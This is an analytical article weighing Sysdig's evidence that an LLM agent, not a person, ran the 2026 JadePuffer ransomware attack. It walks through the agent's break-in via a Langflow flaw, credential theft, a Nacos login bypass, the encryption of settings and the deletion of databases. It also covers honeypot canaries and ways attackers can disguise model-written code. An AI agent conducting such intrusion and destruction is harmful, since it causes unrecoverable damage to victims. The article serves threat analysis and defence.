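# The evidence that an AI agent, not a person, ran the JadePuffer ransomware attack

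## The attack, Sysdig's claim and what Sysdig could see

In a ransomware attack, the attacker breaks into an organisation's computers, encrypts its data so that only the holder of a secret key can read it, and leaves a note demanding money for the key. Until recently, people did this themselves or wrote programs to do it. In July 2026, the cloud security firm Sysdig reported an attack that, in its assessment, a large language model had carried out from the break-in to the ransom note. Sysdig named the attacker JadePuffer.

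A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system trained on text that can write prose and code. On its own it only produces text, so to act on a computer it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools and runs the commands it writes. The harness adds each command's output to the text the model reads next, and the model writes its next command based on that output. An LLM working in this loop is an agent. Programmers use agents to find and fix faults in software, and the same loop of trying something, reading the error and trying again can also be used to break into a server.

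A payload is code or a command that an attacker sends to a target to run there. JadePuffer's payloads were short programs written in Python, and they made up most of Sysdig's evidence.

### The attack in order

CyberScoop's news report *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* dates the attack to late June 2026. Michael Clark (2026), Sysdig's director of threat research, published the firm's account, *JADEPUFFER*, on 1 July.

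The attack began at a server running Langflow, a popular open-source tool for building applications on top of LLMs. Older versions of Langflow have a publicly listed flaw, CVE-2025-3248, in the part of the program that checks a user's code. That part doesn't require users to log in, so anyone who can reach it over the internet can make the server run Python of their choosing. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), a follow-up of 20 July, points out that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had already added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025.

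Once inside, the attacker surveyed the machine and searched it for cryptocurrency wallets, database passwords, and keys to LLM services and cloud accounts. The attacker copied the contents of Langflow's database, then scanned the internal network and found a MinIO store, a file storage system similar to Amazon's S3. The attacker got into it with the default username and password and took a file of credentials, among other things. At one point MinIO returned data in a different format from the one the payload had requested, and the next payload read the new format. The attacker also scheduled a task on the Langflow server that contacted an outside machine every thirty minutes, a common way to keep access.

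The second half of the attack targeted a different server, which Clark calls the true objective. It was a production machine, exposed to the internet, that ran the MySQL database and Nacos, an Alibaba program that stores the settings the parts of a large application use to find and configure each other. The attacker logged in to MySQL as root, the account with full powers, but Sysdig does not know where the password came from. The attacker tried several ways into Nacos: a login bypass known since 2021, a forged login token signed with Nacos's default key, and a new administrator account written straight into the database. The first login with the new account failed, and the attacker fixed the problem 31 seconds later. The attacker also spent about eight minutes testing whether MySQL could be used to break out of its container (the sealed-off compartment in which a program runs) and reach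 the machine underneath.

The attacker then encrypted 1,342 Nacos settings with MySQL's own encryption function, deleted the originals and their history, and left a ransom note in a new database table. Next, the attacker began deleting whole databases. When links between tables blocked one deletion, the next payload switched off the check that enforced those links and deleted the database. The attacker claimed in a code comment to have first backed up the data on another server, but Clark found no evidence of this backup. The encryption key was random, and the payload printed it once without storing it or sending it anywhere, so Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the settings even by paying.

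Clark counts more than 600 distinct payloads over the whole operation. The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an episode of 26 August, gives a looser estimate of 600 to 800, and in it Clark's colleague Crystal Morin puts the extortion phase at about 30 minutes. The techniques were all familiar, and neither Clark nor Morin claims otherwise. Sysdig was interested in who or what had combined them.

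### Where Sysdig was looking from

Investigators of a break-in may have two kinds of record. The target-side record is what an attack leaves on the attacked machine, such as requests, commands and their times. The attacker-side record is the attacker's own logs, prompts, settings or account history with a model provider. For JadePuffer, Sysdig describes only a target-side record, and all of it seems to come from one of the two machines.

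That machine was the Langflow server. Every payload arrived there through the same flaw, as Python written in Base64 (an encoding that turns any data into letters, digits and a few symbols), and the attacker then used the server to attack the second one. A recorder on the Langflow server could therefore capture the code aimed at both servers, but nothing on the attacker's side. Clark says Sysdig has "no visibility into JADEPUFFER's system prompt or agent configuration". The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator gives a model before it starts work.

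Sysdig therefore could not directly see which model was at work, if one was. CyberScoop reports that Sysdig found evidence of several models in the attack, but Clark's own account names no model as the one running it. Clark mentions OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini as services whose keys the attacker was trying to steal, which is little evidence of which tools the attacker already had.

Was the Langflow server a real company's machine? Probably not. It looks like a honeypot, a decoy system that defenders put online for attackers to break into, so as to record what they do. The builders of one such network, described in *Hunting for AI hackers LLM agent honeypot*, gave their servers weak passwords and made them easy to find through Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Neither of Clark's written accounts of JadePuffer calls the Langflow server a honeypot,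 and nor does anyone on the podcast. But the circumstantial evidence is good:

- Clark writes that the stolen credentials file landed "inside the jail" and that the system logged it as a captured artifact. A jail, in this sense, is an enclosure that keeps an intruder away from the real machine.
- On the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast Clark said that Sysdig was able to "seed that system" with hidden text meant for an LLM to find. Sysdig had used a similar canary (planted text or data whose use shows that someone or something has read it) against another attacker, who came in through marimo, a programming notebook. That is an odd thing to leave lying about on a customer's working server.
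- Sysdig was already running decoys of this kind. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the firm had put out a fleet of vulnerable Langflow honeypots in March, within hours of the announcement of a different flaw.
- In July the attacker came back to the same Langflow server and got in through the same hole, as Clark relates in the follow-up, with Sysdig still recording. An owner with something to lose would presumably have closed it.

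The attacker used the Langflow server to attack somebody else's database. That would be unusual if the server was a honeypot, because people who run honeypots normally restrict outgoing traffic to prevent such attacks. The restrictions may have failed or been loose. I don't consider the point settled, but a honeypot is still by far the most likely explanation. If the server was one, the credentials and files that the attacker found in the first half of the attack were probably bait.

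Clark describes the second server as a victim's production machine and blacks out the names of its databases. On the podcast, he calls it a "third-party server". Sysdig has not named the victim, and it cites no logs from that server or statement by its owner. Its knowledge of the damage therefore appears to come from the commands that passed through Langflow and any responses to them.

How much of the payloads' output Sysdig could see is hard to establish. Clark reports that a login attempt produced no token and that the forged Nacos token met with the words "custom secret in use", as though Sysdig had read these replies. That suggests that Sysdig could see output returning from the second server through the first, but the quoted words might equally be a message that the attacker's own payload printed on failure. The payload that made the encryption key ran on the Langflow server and printed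 the key there, so if Sysdig had recorded everything printed on that machine, it would have had the key and the victim's settings would not be lost. Perhaps Sysdig captured only some of the output, or Clark inferred some of the replies from the payloads that followed them. This matters because part of the case for an agent rests on how the attacker responded to errors, and an error that Sysdig recorded is stronger evidence than one it inferred.

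Two minutes after leaving the ransom note, the attacker replaced it with a version that gave the number of settings as 1,342. Clark repeats the number as fact, and it may well be right, but no independent count is on record.

The second server was open to the internet, so the attacker could have reached it directly from any other machine, before or during the attack. No recorder on the Langflow server could have captured that traffic, so Sysdig would not have seen it. The unexplained root password indicates that something happened out of Sysdig's sight.

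### Four explanations

Four explanations cover most of the ways an attacker could have left a record like Sysdig's. They differ in who chooses the next step and when.

In a hand-operated attack, a person chooses each step during the attack and writes or types it. For example, an intruder might break into a hotel's booking server, list the files, read through them, find a password in one and try it on the database.

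In a scripted attack, a person also makes the choices, but does so beforehand, by writing a program with fixed steps and fallbacks. The program might try twenty common passwords on each of ten thousand databases, encrypt whatever opens, and switch to a second method of encryption if the first returns an error that its programmer foresaw. The security firm Truesec points out that some ransomware groups specialising in small victims automated their work with scripts long before AI came into wide use. Scripted attacks can also be easy to spot. In the March episode, Sysdig watched four internet addresses send its honeypots the same code, with only the address for the reply changed.

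An AI-assisted attacker asks an LLM for code or advice but decides on each step. If the hotel's database rejects a command, for example, the attacker pastes the error message into a chatbot, gets back a corrected program, looks it over and sends it.

In an agent-driven attack, an agent chooses and runs the steps, though a person may have launched it and given it a goal. Here the attacker gives the agent the hotel's address, tells it to find the guest database and hold it to ransom, and takes no further part. The agent has the same command rejected, reads the same error and sends the same corrected program.

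Those last two examples end with identical code arriving at the hotel, so AI-assisted and agent-driven attacks are the hardest pair to tell apart from the target's side. An LLM wrote the payload in both, so its style, comments and fluency with obscure software fit either. The two differ in whether a person made a decision between the error and the correction. That happens at the attacker's end, so the target's records don't show it. Someone with the attacker's own logs could often tell within minutes.

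Sysdig argues that the timeline and the scripts can distinguish an agent from a person prompting an LLM. In its account, a person who prompts an LLM while moving through a network leaves noticeable gaps to think, and their changing prompts show up as changes in the scripts, whereas an agent does not pause. The idea is reasonable, and long gaps before every difficult step would certainly be evidence against an agent acting alone. But the inference from timing is weaker than it looks. An agent can stall because its model is slow or its provider limits the rate of requests, and Clark conceded on the podcast that LLMs are "kind of slow in some ways". A person can also be quick, particularly if the LLM does all the reading and writing and the person only has to approve.

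That last arrangement, in which a person approves each command before it runs, is common in ordinary programming, and many harnesses support it. It falls on the border between the two explanations because it depends on how much the person actually decides. The attack is AI-assisted if they study each proposal and reject some, but closer to agent-run if they approve six hundred commands without reading them. Different explanations can also apply to different stages of the same attack. For example, a script might find the vulnerable server and an agent might take over once it is open.

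### What Sysdig claimed

Clark calls the attack "what we assess to be the first documented case of agentic ransomware", meaning "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end by a large language model". Threat analysts usually say "assess" when they are judging from incomplete evidence, as Clark is here.

The ransomware is the new element in the JadePuffer attack, as Sysdig had reported agents in attacks before. In May, *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) described how an attacker had used an LLM agent to get from a software flaw to an internal database. By the August podcast, Sysdig was tracking more than 100 of what it calls agentic threat actors, which Clark's July report defines as operators "whose attack capability is delivered by an AI agent" instead of by a toolkit that a human drives.

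An operator in that sense can be a person, as Clark acknowledges. "There's always a human behind it", Clark said on the podcast, adding that how that human starts the LLM does not much matter. "End-to-end" therefore covers only the period from the break-in to the ransom note, and a person could still have prepared the attack and picked the victim. Read this way, Sysdig's claim is that the attack was agent-driven, in the sense given above.

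Clark's summary is less careful about the alternatives. Clark concludes that "an autonomous agent" ran the attack, and rejects two alternatives: that a person was at the controls, or that the attacker used tools with preset steps. These are the hand-operated and scripted explanations. The summary leaves out the AI-assisted explanation, in which a person works step by step with an LLM's help, although that alternative is the hardest to rule out with this evidence.

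Clark gives four lines of evidence and calls them independent. The first is that the payloads contained plain-English comments explaining why the attacker was taking each step. The second is how quickly and accurately the attacker diagnosed and corrected failures, especially in the 31-second repair. The third is that the attacker acted on planted text in a way that made sense only if someone or something had understood it. The fourth is that the Bitcoin address in the ransom note is also a standard example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, so it may have come from a model's training data.

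Clark presents the fourth line of evidence, the address, as an open question because it also belongs to a live wallet and the operator may have supplied it. In a follow-up nearly three weeks later, Clark restated the case for autonomy using only the first three lines.

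## What the attacker's code and comments show

A comment in a program is a note in ordinary language that the computer ignores. Programmers write comments for colleagues, or for themselves to read months later. An attacker who sends a few lines of Python to run once on someone else's server has no such reader in mind. JadePuffer's payloads nevertheless contained many comments, and Clark puts them first among the evidence that a model drove the attack.

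### The comments in the payloads

The most striking comment comes from the end of the attack, when the attacker was deleting databases. Above a list of the victim's databases, the attacker wrote "High-ROI databases to drop" (ROI means return on investment) and added an unverified claim to have backed up the data. The attacker then deleted another database and had the payload print a remark that this one was the largest, so it should go too. That remark was output for whoever or whatever read the results, not a comment in the code.

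While looking for a way out of the MySQL container, the attacker also numbered the five checks in one payload, from "Test 1" to "Test 5". The first two checked whether MySQL could write a file and read it back, and the others tried to read files that reveal details of the container or give control over it. After two more payloads of this kind, the attacker deleted a test table, wrote a small file with "cleanup" in its name, printed "cleanup marker written" and moved on to the encryption. Clark considers this marker uncharacteristic of a fixed script written by a person, and interprets it as an agent signalling that it has finished one task and is ready for the next.

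The marker is the weakest of these examples. People who write installers and maintenance scripts often leave marker files so that a later step can check whether an earlier one finished. Clark reports no later step that looked for this one. The marker was also a poor way to tidy up, because it added a file to the server. Nothing in the code that Clark prints removes the file from Test 1.

Clark argues that people do not annotate throwaway commands like this, whereas LLMs do so by default. The point about LLMs has good support. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found a higher proportion of comments in AI-written files than in human-written ones. The point about people is roughly right, but it has exceptions. Some payloads were much longer than one line, such as the 15-line one that repaired the administrator account, and a person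 might well comment a program of that length. Attackers also reuse code, including its comments, from their own collections and from public sites.

It is hard to tell how common the comments were, because Clark doesn't say how many payloads had them. Clark describes the payloads as "saturated" with commentary that explains why the attacker took each action. Yet most of the comments that Clark prints only name the next step, such as creating a user or dropping a table, and only the High-ROI comment gives anything like a motive. The two MinIO payloads in the report have no comments at all. Clark may have trimmed some payloads for publication and added to others. The note "printed once; never stored or sent" beside the encryption key reads more like an analyst's remark than an attacker's.

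The content of the comments matters more than their number. An attack program that an LLM had written at a person's request a week earlier would probably also have been full of comments, so comments alone are compatible with a scripted attack. But a general-purpose program couldn't have listed this victim's databases by name. The author of that payload, human or model, must have seen the list first, though in principle that could have happened on an earlier visit to the database server that Sysdig had no way of recording.

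Another comment is harder to explain that way. When the attacker rebuilt the administrator account after the failed login, the comment referred to a "proper hash" (the scrambled form in which a server stores a password). The wording suggests that the author knew something was wrong with the previous hash, which was less than a minute old. A prewritten fallback could contain the same words, but only if its programmer had foreseen that particular failure.

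When the attacker returned in July, one of the scripts again had numbered steps. Clark also cites the help text in the attacker's new encryption program as an example of an agent documenting its own work. This is much weaker evidence, because command-line programs normally have help text, whoever wrote them.

### The intrusion of 10 May 2026

Sysdig first made a similar argument in its report on an attack two months earlier. On 10 May 2026, an attacker broke into a server running the marimo notebook, found two sets of cloud credentials there, and used them to fetch a private key from AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's store for passwords and keys. The key gave access to a bastion, a gateway server through which staff reach machines on an internal network. In eight sessions on the bastion, totalling 113 seconds, the attacker searched the machine and copied the contents of a PostgreSQL database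 behind it.

Clark assumed that the attack was automated. The question was whether somebody had written the commands before the session or a model was composing them during it. His claim covers only what happened after the break-in, and his evidence comes mostly from those 113 seconds. The attacker waited between stealing the cloud credentials and first using them, and Clark attributes the delay to a transfer from one set of tools to another. His text gives the delay as four minutes, but the timestamps in the same report put it at just over an hour, so a person would have had plenty of time to step in.

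Clark describes four signatures of an agent in the record of the bastion sessions.

#### A guess at a table

The attacker's last three commands went to the database. The attacker first requested a list of its tables, then eight seconds later everything in a table called "credential", and 22 seconds after that the contents of six tables, including "credential" again. The six names resemble the tables of a Langflow database, but no release of Langflow has had a table called "credential". Clark also found nothing on the bastion to show which application the database belonged to. Clark argues that a tested script would not include a table missing from the application it was written for, but that a model working from a general idea of what such databases contain might include one.

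This argument depends on what the first command returned, which Clark does not show. If it returned the list of tables, the attacker had no need to guess. Clark does say that the attacker obtained the database's schema, the layout of its tables. But the command as printed should have failed. It has single quotation marks inside single quotation marks, and a Unix shell removes the inner pair. PostgreSQL would then have treated the word between them as a column name and returned an error. In that case the attacker probably did guess.

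On either reading, it seems likely that the attacker wrote the commands live, because a script would have little reason to fetch the same table twice in half a minute. But the attacker needn't have been a model, since a person who had worked with a few AI tools could have made the same guess.

#### A planning remark

One block of commands opened with a comment in Chinese that means "see what else we can do", followed by ordinary shell code that searched for passwords and keys. As Clark puts it, a prewritten script has no internal monologue. The comment sounds like someone or something thinking between steps, and it would be strange in a program meant for use on many targets.

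Clark accepts that a person at a keyboard could leave such a comment. The argument against a person is that the commands came from six internet addresses at a "sub-second" pace, but neither point is strong. The attacker was sending traffic through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code on machines around the world, and Clark explains that Cloudflare chooses which location each request passes through. The changes of address therefore took no effort and don't show who was composing the commands. Clark also gives the pace as one block every ten seconds, which fits eight sessions in 113 seconds far better than a sub-second pace does.

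#### Commands shaped for a machine reader

The way the attacker wrote the commands is the most interesting of the signatures. An agent's model gets the output of each command as one block of text and can read only a limited amount at a time. Clark lists five habits that suit a reader of this kind:

- **Separators.** The attacker printed a line of dashes between one check and the next. A person typing commands one at a time sees a fresh prompt after each, and a script already knows what it ran. A reader who gets all the results in one block needs the dashes to tell them apart.
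- **Bundling.** The attacker sent the six table requests as a single command, so that all the answers came back together. An agent saves five rounds of the loop in this way.
- **Capped output.** Two of the database commands returned only the first 30 or 40 lines. A thief with a script would normally save everything to a file, but long output would fill up the space that a model has for reading.
- **No pager.** PostgreSQL's command-line program can show long results one screen at a time and wait for a key press. The attacker turned that feature off, which makes sense if nobody is there to press the key.
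- **Discarded errors.** The attacker threw away error messages, which keeps clutter out of the model's text.

Clark concedes that any one of these habits could appear in a well-made script by a person, and bases the case on finding all five within two minutes. That is fair, but the habits are less independent than they look. Anyone who sends a remote machine several commands at once and wants to read the output together has a reason to use separators, bundle the commands and avoid a pager.

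The discarded errors fit the theory least well, because an agent adapts by reading what went wrong and so has a good reason to keep error messages. Clark's case for JadePuffer also depends on an attacker who responded to failures. Contrary to what Clark says, the attacker did not discard errors every time. The command that requested the list of tables and the first request for "credential" both included any error messages in the output.

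A more serious problem is that an LLM can be the intended reader of a command's output without controlling the attack. Separators and short output are just as useful to a chatbot whose user pastes the results back to it as they are to an agent, so the chatbot may write its commands the same way. The format of a command can therefore suggest that an LLM was going to read the result, but it can't show how the result reached the LLM.

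JadePuffer's code has a similar feature, which Clark doesn't mention. The payload that stole the credentials file from MinIO saved the whole file to disk but printed only the first 3,000 characters.

#### Values lifted from earlier output

The attacker kept using the output of earlier commands. The database password came from a file that the attacker had displayed shortly before, and the name of the secret to fetch from Amazon came from a list that the attacker had requested 20 seconds earlier. The programmer of a fixed script can't know in advance what such a list will contain but, as Clark acknowledges, can include code to pick the right item out of it. Clark finds it telling that the attacker was inconsistent, using earlier output where it was easy to copy but guessing the table names. An LLM might well behave like that, but so might a person in a hurry, and intruders routinely use passwords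 they have just found.

Together, the four signatures are decent evidence against a script fixed in advance. They are much less useful for telling an agent from a person using a chatbot, because Clark was trying to answer a different question.

### Model-written code in people's hands

Investigators have found heavily commented, probably LLM-written code in attacks that they don't attribute to agents. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* (2026) describes an early 2026 ransomware attack by Hive0163, IBM's name for a cluster of criminals behind several large attacks with the Interlock ransomware. On an infected server, IBM's X-Force security team found an unfamiliar script, which it called Slopoly. The script was a backdoor that reported to the attackers' server every 30 seconds, checked for new commands every 50 seconds and ran whatever it received. Hive0163 used it to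 keep access to the infected server for more than a week.

IBM thinks an LLM probably wrote Slopoly. The script had extensive comments, careful logging and error handling, and accurately named variables. It also contained an unused function, perhaps left over from several rounds of work with a model. One comment called the program "polymorphic", a term for malware that rewrites its own code to avoid detection, but Slopoly couldn't do this.

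That false label is a better clue than the number of comments, because a person who wrote the program would have known what it could do. Other investigators have relied on similar mistakes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a criminal attack script that included tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score for the flaw it exploited. Google had high confidence that a model had helped to find and exploit the flaw.

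JadePuffer's ransom note also made a false, or at least doubtful, claim that the attacker had used AES-256 encryption. As Clark points out, MySQL's function uses the weaker AES-128 unless someone changes the setting. But people who write ransom notes have a reason to exaggerate, so the claim is weak evidence about the author.

IBM classifies Slopoly as AI-driven malware development, which it distinguishes from attacks in which an AI makes the decisions. On this view, the criminals used a model to write the tool and ran the attack themselves. IBM could not recover the commands that Hive0163 sent through the backdoor, so the case does not prove that a person chose each one, but nothing in the comments suggests that an agent did.

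AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a case in which the human role is clearer. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker's reconnaissance program showed several signs of AI authorship, including comments that merely repeated the names of its functions. Amazon could also read the attacker's plans and notes, which were on a publicly accessible server. They showed that an individual or small group had used at least two commercial AI services for plans and code. In one instance, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network and asked for a step-by-step plan to get further in. When conditions differed from the plan, the attacker struggled to adapt and usually moved on to an easier target.

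An investigator with only the victims' evidence would have seen commented, model-written code in a fast and very large campaign, and would have been wrong to conclude from the comments that an agent ran it.

Sysdig had earlier drawn a more modest conclusion from this sort of text. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes a November 2025 attack on an Amazon cloud account. One of the attacker's scripts had comments in Serbian and thorough error handling. Brucato and Clark took these, and the speed at which the script was written, as strong signs that an LLM had generated it. Another script tried to download code from a GitHub page that does not exist, and the attacker tried to enter accounts with made-up numbers such as 123456789012. Brucato and Clark also suspected that LLMs had helped with decisions during the attack, but they still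 called it "AI-assisted". If Sysdig was right to call JadePuffer agentic, the comments can't be what distinguishes it from the 2025 attack.

### How reliably can anyone recognise LLM-written code?

These investigators all judged by eye that a model had written the code, and none gives an error rate for such judgements. Morin (2026), in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, calls JadePuffer's annotations one of the most obvious ways to tell LLM-written code from a human attacker's. Tests of automatic detectors give less reason for confidence that the two can be told apart.

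In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) collected about two million code samples from people and 77 models. They trained detectors on solutions to algorithm problems in three programming languages, then tested them on other material. They scored the results with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights human and AI code equally. The detectors averaged 0.63 on the kind of code used in training. On other kinds of software in the same languages, they averaged 0.20, well below the 0.46 expected from random guessing.

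The detectors can mistake human-written code for AI-written code, which matters for JadePuffer. Orel and colleagues found some human-written programs that every detector labelled as AI, but no AI-written program that every detector missed. In unfamiliar kinds of code, explanatory words and even the symbol that introduces a comment in some languages often pushed the detectors towards wrongly labelling the code as AI. Of the samples that a person had begun and a model had completed or rewritten, the best detector labelled 58 per cent as purely AI-written.

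A general-purpose LLM may be better than a specialised detector at recognising AI-written code. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, tested both on 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and seven by different AI tools. Two of the three specialised detectors labelled nearly everything AI-written. When asked only for a verdict, GPT-5-mini scored between 0.75 and 0.95 on F1, which here measures how well it picked out the human programs. When Djire told it to look first at features such as comments and variable names, its scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.73. Claude Sonnet 5 improved with the same instruction, so we can't conclude that comments always mislead. The test was also very small, with only 18 human programs.

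It is unclear how far these results apply to an attack. Orel and colleagues left out very short programs and did not cover shell commands, which made up most of the record from the bastion. An analyst with hundreds of payloads from one attacker also has far more evidence than a detector with a single file. The poor scores do show that judgments about AI authorship can be wrong, and that the errors tend to be human code mistaken for a model's. Clark was still very probably right about who wrote JadePuffer's code, given the number of signs that agree.

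An attacker can delete comments automatically before sending the code, or tell the model to leave them out. *MultiAIGCD* (2025) reports that when models were given that instruction, most of the programs they wrote had no comments, though a few still did. A lack of comments is therefore not evidence that a person wrote the code.

Code can still show signs that a model wrote it after the comments are removed. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) tested a detector on two sets of programming exercises with the comments stripped out. Given one human-written program and one LLM-written program, the detector would rate the LLM's as more likely to be AI-written about 94 per cent of the time on one set and 91 per cent on the other. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports that classifiers that identify which model wrote a program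 rely more on its deeper structure than on surface style. But small changes can fool other detectors. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) gives two examples in which changes like those a person makes by renaming variables switched the verdict from near-certain "LLM" to near-certain "human".

The comments would be just as easy to fake. A person could type "High-ROI databases to drop" in a few seconds, or ask a model to add similar comments throughout an old script. Morin raises a related worry about another kind of trace, prompt wording that leaks into the code a model writes, and asks how soon attackers will falsify it to mislead defenders.

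Attackers already use models to disguise their code. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined CANFAIL, malware used against Ukrainian organisations, and found long stretches of harmless code that served only to hide the harmful part. Comments in the program marked the unused stretches. Google infers that the attackers asked a model for filler and that the model labelled it as unused. The attackers evidently never deleted the labels, even though they wanted to deceive anyone examining the program.

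Such carelessness is also the most likely explanation for JadePuffer's comments. There is no sign that the attacker planted them, and doing so in June 2026 would have been odd. Faked comments will become more plausible as attackers learn that analysts look for them.

### Which explanations the text weakens

The comments are much more likely if a model wrote the payloads than if a person did, so they are strong evidence against a manual attack in which the attacker wrote the code without an LLM. The payloads could still have come from a person with an unusual habit of commenting or a store of borrowed code, but that is unlikely.

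The comments are weaker evidence against a pre-written script, since a person could have had an LLM write one in advance. The content of particular payloads is stronger evidence, especially the list of this victim's databases and the promise of a "proper hash" after a bad one. A script with many fallbacks could explain some of this, and an earlier, unseen visit to the server could explain the list of databases. But the script's programmer would have needed remarkable foresight, and this explanation is clearly less likely than that the payloads were written during the attack.

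The AI-assisted and agent-driven explanations come out of this almost level, since in both a model writes the payloads after seeing earlier results.

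## How fast the attacker corrected its errors

If a person made decisions during the JadePuffer attack, they most likely did so just after something went wrong. A person copying errors into a chatbot and code back out should take longer than an agent, and the delay should be visible in the target-side record. Clark therefore calls the attacker's quick repairs the most precise evidence of autonomy. The main example is a failed login that the attacker fixed in about half a minute.

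### The failed login

By this point the attacker had full control of the MySQL database where Nacos keeps its user accounts, and could add an administrator account directly. Nacos hashes each password with a function called bcrypt, stores the hash, and checks the password typed at login against it. To log in with the new account, the attacker therefore needed to store a valid bcrypt hash with it.

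Clark gives the times to the second:

| Time (UTC) | Gap | What the attacker did |
|---|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | | Wrote the new account into the database |
| 19:34:36 | 12 s | Tried to log in, without success |
| 19:34:48 | 12 s | Tried Nacos's default login and made a new hash for a simpler password |
| 19:35:07 | 19 s | Deleted the account and rebuilt it with a hash made in a different way |
| 19:35:18 | 11 s | Logged in |

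Sysdig's headline figure of 31 seconds is the time from the failed login to the payload that fixed it (12 plus 19 seconds). The successful login came 42 seconds after the failed one, and the whole sequence took 54 seconds.

The fault was probably in how the attacker made the first hash. The payload started a second Python program to run bcrypt and stored its output. The second program might not have found the bcrypt library, which can happen when a machine has two installations of Python and only one has the library. If so, it would have printed nothing, and the payload would have stored a blank, which no password matches. The 15-line repair loaded bcrypt directly, printed its version number to confirm it was there, and made the hash without a second program.

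Clark is right to state this explanation as an "if", because the attacker changed the password as well as the method. The first password contained symbols that can get garbled in a web request, so the simpler password might have solved the problem. But the version check and the comment about a "proper hash" show that the attacker blamed the hash.

It is less clear how the attacker found this out. Clark compares the attacker with a person "reading an error message", but the attacker may not have seen one. In the code Clark prints, the first payload captured the second program's errors and never displayed them, so the attacker may have known only that the login had failed.

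The next payload makes sense in that position. Trying the default login would show whether Nacos was accepting logins, and a simpler password would avoid any problem caused by symbols. The attacker made the new hash by the same faulty method, so it had presumably not yet found the cause. Clark doesn't print this payload, but if the payload displayed the hash, the attacker would have seen a blank instead of 60 characters. In that case, the attacker diagnosed the real fault and wrote the repair within 19 seconds, which is more impressive than 31.

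### Why the repairs count against a script

Most scripts recover from errors in general ways, such as waiting and trying again or moving on to the next password in a list. A script can make a repair that fits one particular fault only if its programmer predicted that fault and wrote the remedy in advance.

It is very hard to believe that the failed login and its fix were planned in advance. A programmer who knew that the second program might print nothing would have checked for blank output, or loaded bcrypt directly from the start. Nobody would plan to store a bad hash, fail to log in, make another hash in the same way and only then switch to the method that works. The second attempt with the same faulty method is good evidence that the attacker was improvising.

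Clark describes three more corrections, without giving times for any of them. They vary in strength.

The first is the change of format at the MinIO file store, where the attacker asked for a list in JSON, a common text format for data, and received XML. A programmer who knew the system would have expected XML, because Amazon's S3, which MinIO imitates, also sends its lists that way, and a careful script could handle both formats. Still, the natural reading is that the attacker changed format in response to the XML.

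The forged login token is much weaker evidence. The attacker gave up on forging tokens after the server turned out not to use Nacos's default key, but a script can also give up on a method that fails. Clark says the attacker was trying several ways into Nacos at once, so there may have been no change of plan. And if the words "custom secret in use" came from the attacker's own payload, whoever wrote it had foreseen this failure.

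The last correction came after the database deletion was blocked. The attacker switched off the check on links between tables, tried the deletion again and switched the check back on. Clark argues that the attacker must have understood why the deletion had failed. That is probably right, although switching off the check is a standard fix that a programmer might include in a script as a precaution.

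It is also unclear how smoothly this went. On the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Clark recalled the attacker trying "different things" to get around the links, which sounds like more than one attempt. The printed code also has a flaw. It changes the setting for the whole server, which in MySQL affects only connections opened afterwards, so the attacker's own connection should have kept the check on. Clark may have shortened the code, or an earlier attempt may already have changed the setting. If neither happened, the attacker identified the right cause but applied a fix that should not have worked.

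The corrections are strong evidence against a fixed script, mostly because of the failed login. Only their timing might show whether they came from an agent or from a person using a chatbot.

### More than 600 payloads

Clark also relies on the number of payloads. The attacker sent more than 600 in what Clark calls a "compressed window", but Clark doesn't say when that window started or ended. The 30 minutes that Sysdig mentioned on the podcast cover only the extortion phase.

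During the 54-second login sequence, the attacker sent a payload every 13.5 seconds on average. At that pace, a rough estimate of the window for 600 payloads is two and a quarter hours, and half an hour would be enough for only about 130. Sending all 600 in half an hour would mean one every three seconds, much faster than any step for which Clark gives a time. That would suggest that several agents were working at once, or that scripts were sending some of the payloads.

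The pace may also have varied a lot. Clark says the attempts to break out of the MySQL container lasted about eight minutes, but mentions only four payloads from that stage. If there were no others, the average gap between payloads was well over two minutes, which is plenty of time for a person to read and think. But Clark may well have left some out.

On the podcast, Clark called the volume "indirect" evidence and said it was "just not possible" that a human had produced it. People usually do much less on honeypots. *Measuring and Clustering Network Attackers using Medium-Interaction Honeypots* (2022) reports only 46 apparently human sessions in 2.6 million successful logins. Those sessions averaged about six commands, with a maximum of 22. But those honeypots imitated a server and may have given visitors little to do, while JadePuffer's attacker had two real systems to work through.

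Whether the 600 payloads are evidence against a script depends on how many were really different programs, each written in response to the last, and Clark has published only a handful of the payloads. Their number alone is not evidence, because a few lines of code can send thousands of distinct payloads by changing one address in each.

### The scripts of July

When the attacker came back in July, Sysdig recorded a second series of timed revisions. The attacker was inside a container and wanted to run a new encryption program, ENCFORGE, on the host machine. After an attempt to download the program failed, the attacker wrote a series of scripts to copy it out of the container and start it.

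In the text of the follow-up, Clark counts six scripts in five minutes and 24 seconds, but his table lists seven versions over five minutes and 27 seconds, from 12:07:01 to 12:12:28. Perhaps he counted only the revisions after the first version. In the table, the versions are 24, 43, 31, 22, 63 and 144 seconds apart.

Clark says each version corrected a specific failure in the one before, but he prints none of the error messages. Some of the changes look like corrections. For example, the third version assumed a process on the machine had a particular number, and the sixth looked the number up. The fifth stopped depending on an outside program to send its requests. The seventh, however, moved on to the next stage of the attack, adding the real encryption run and a check on the results.

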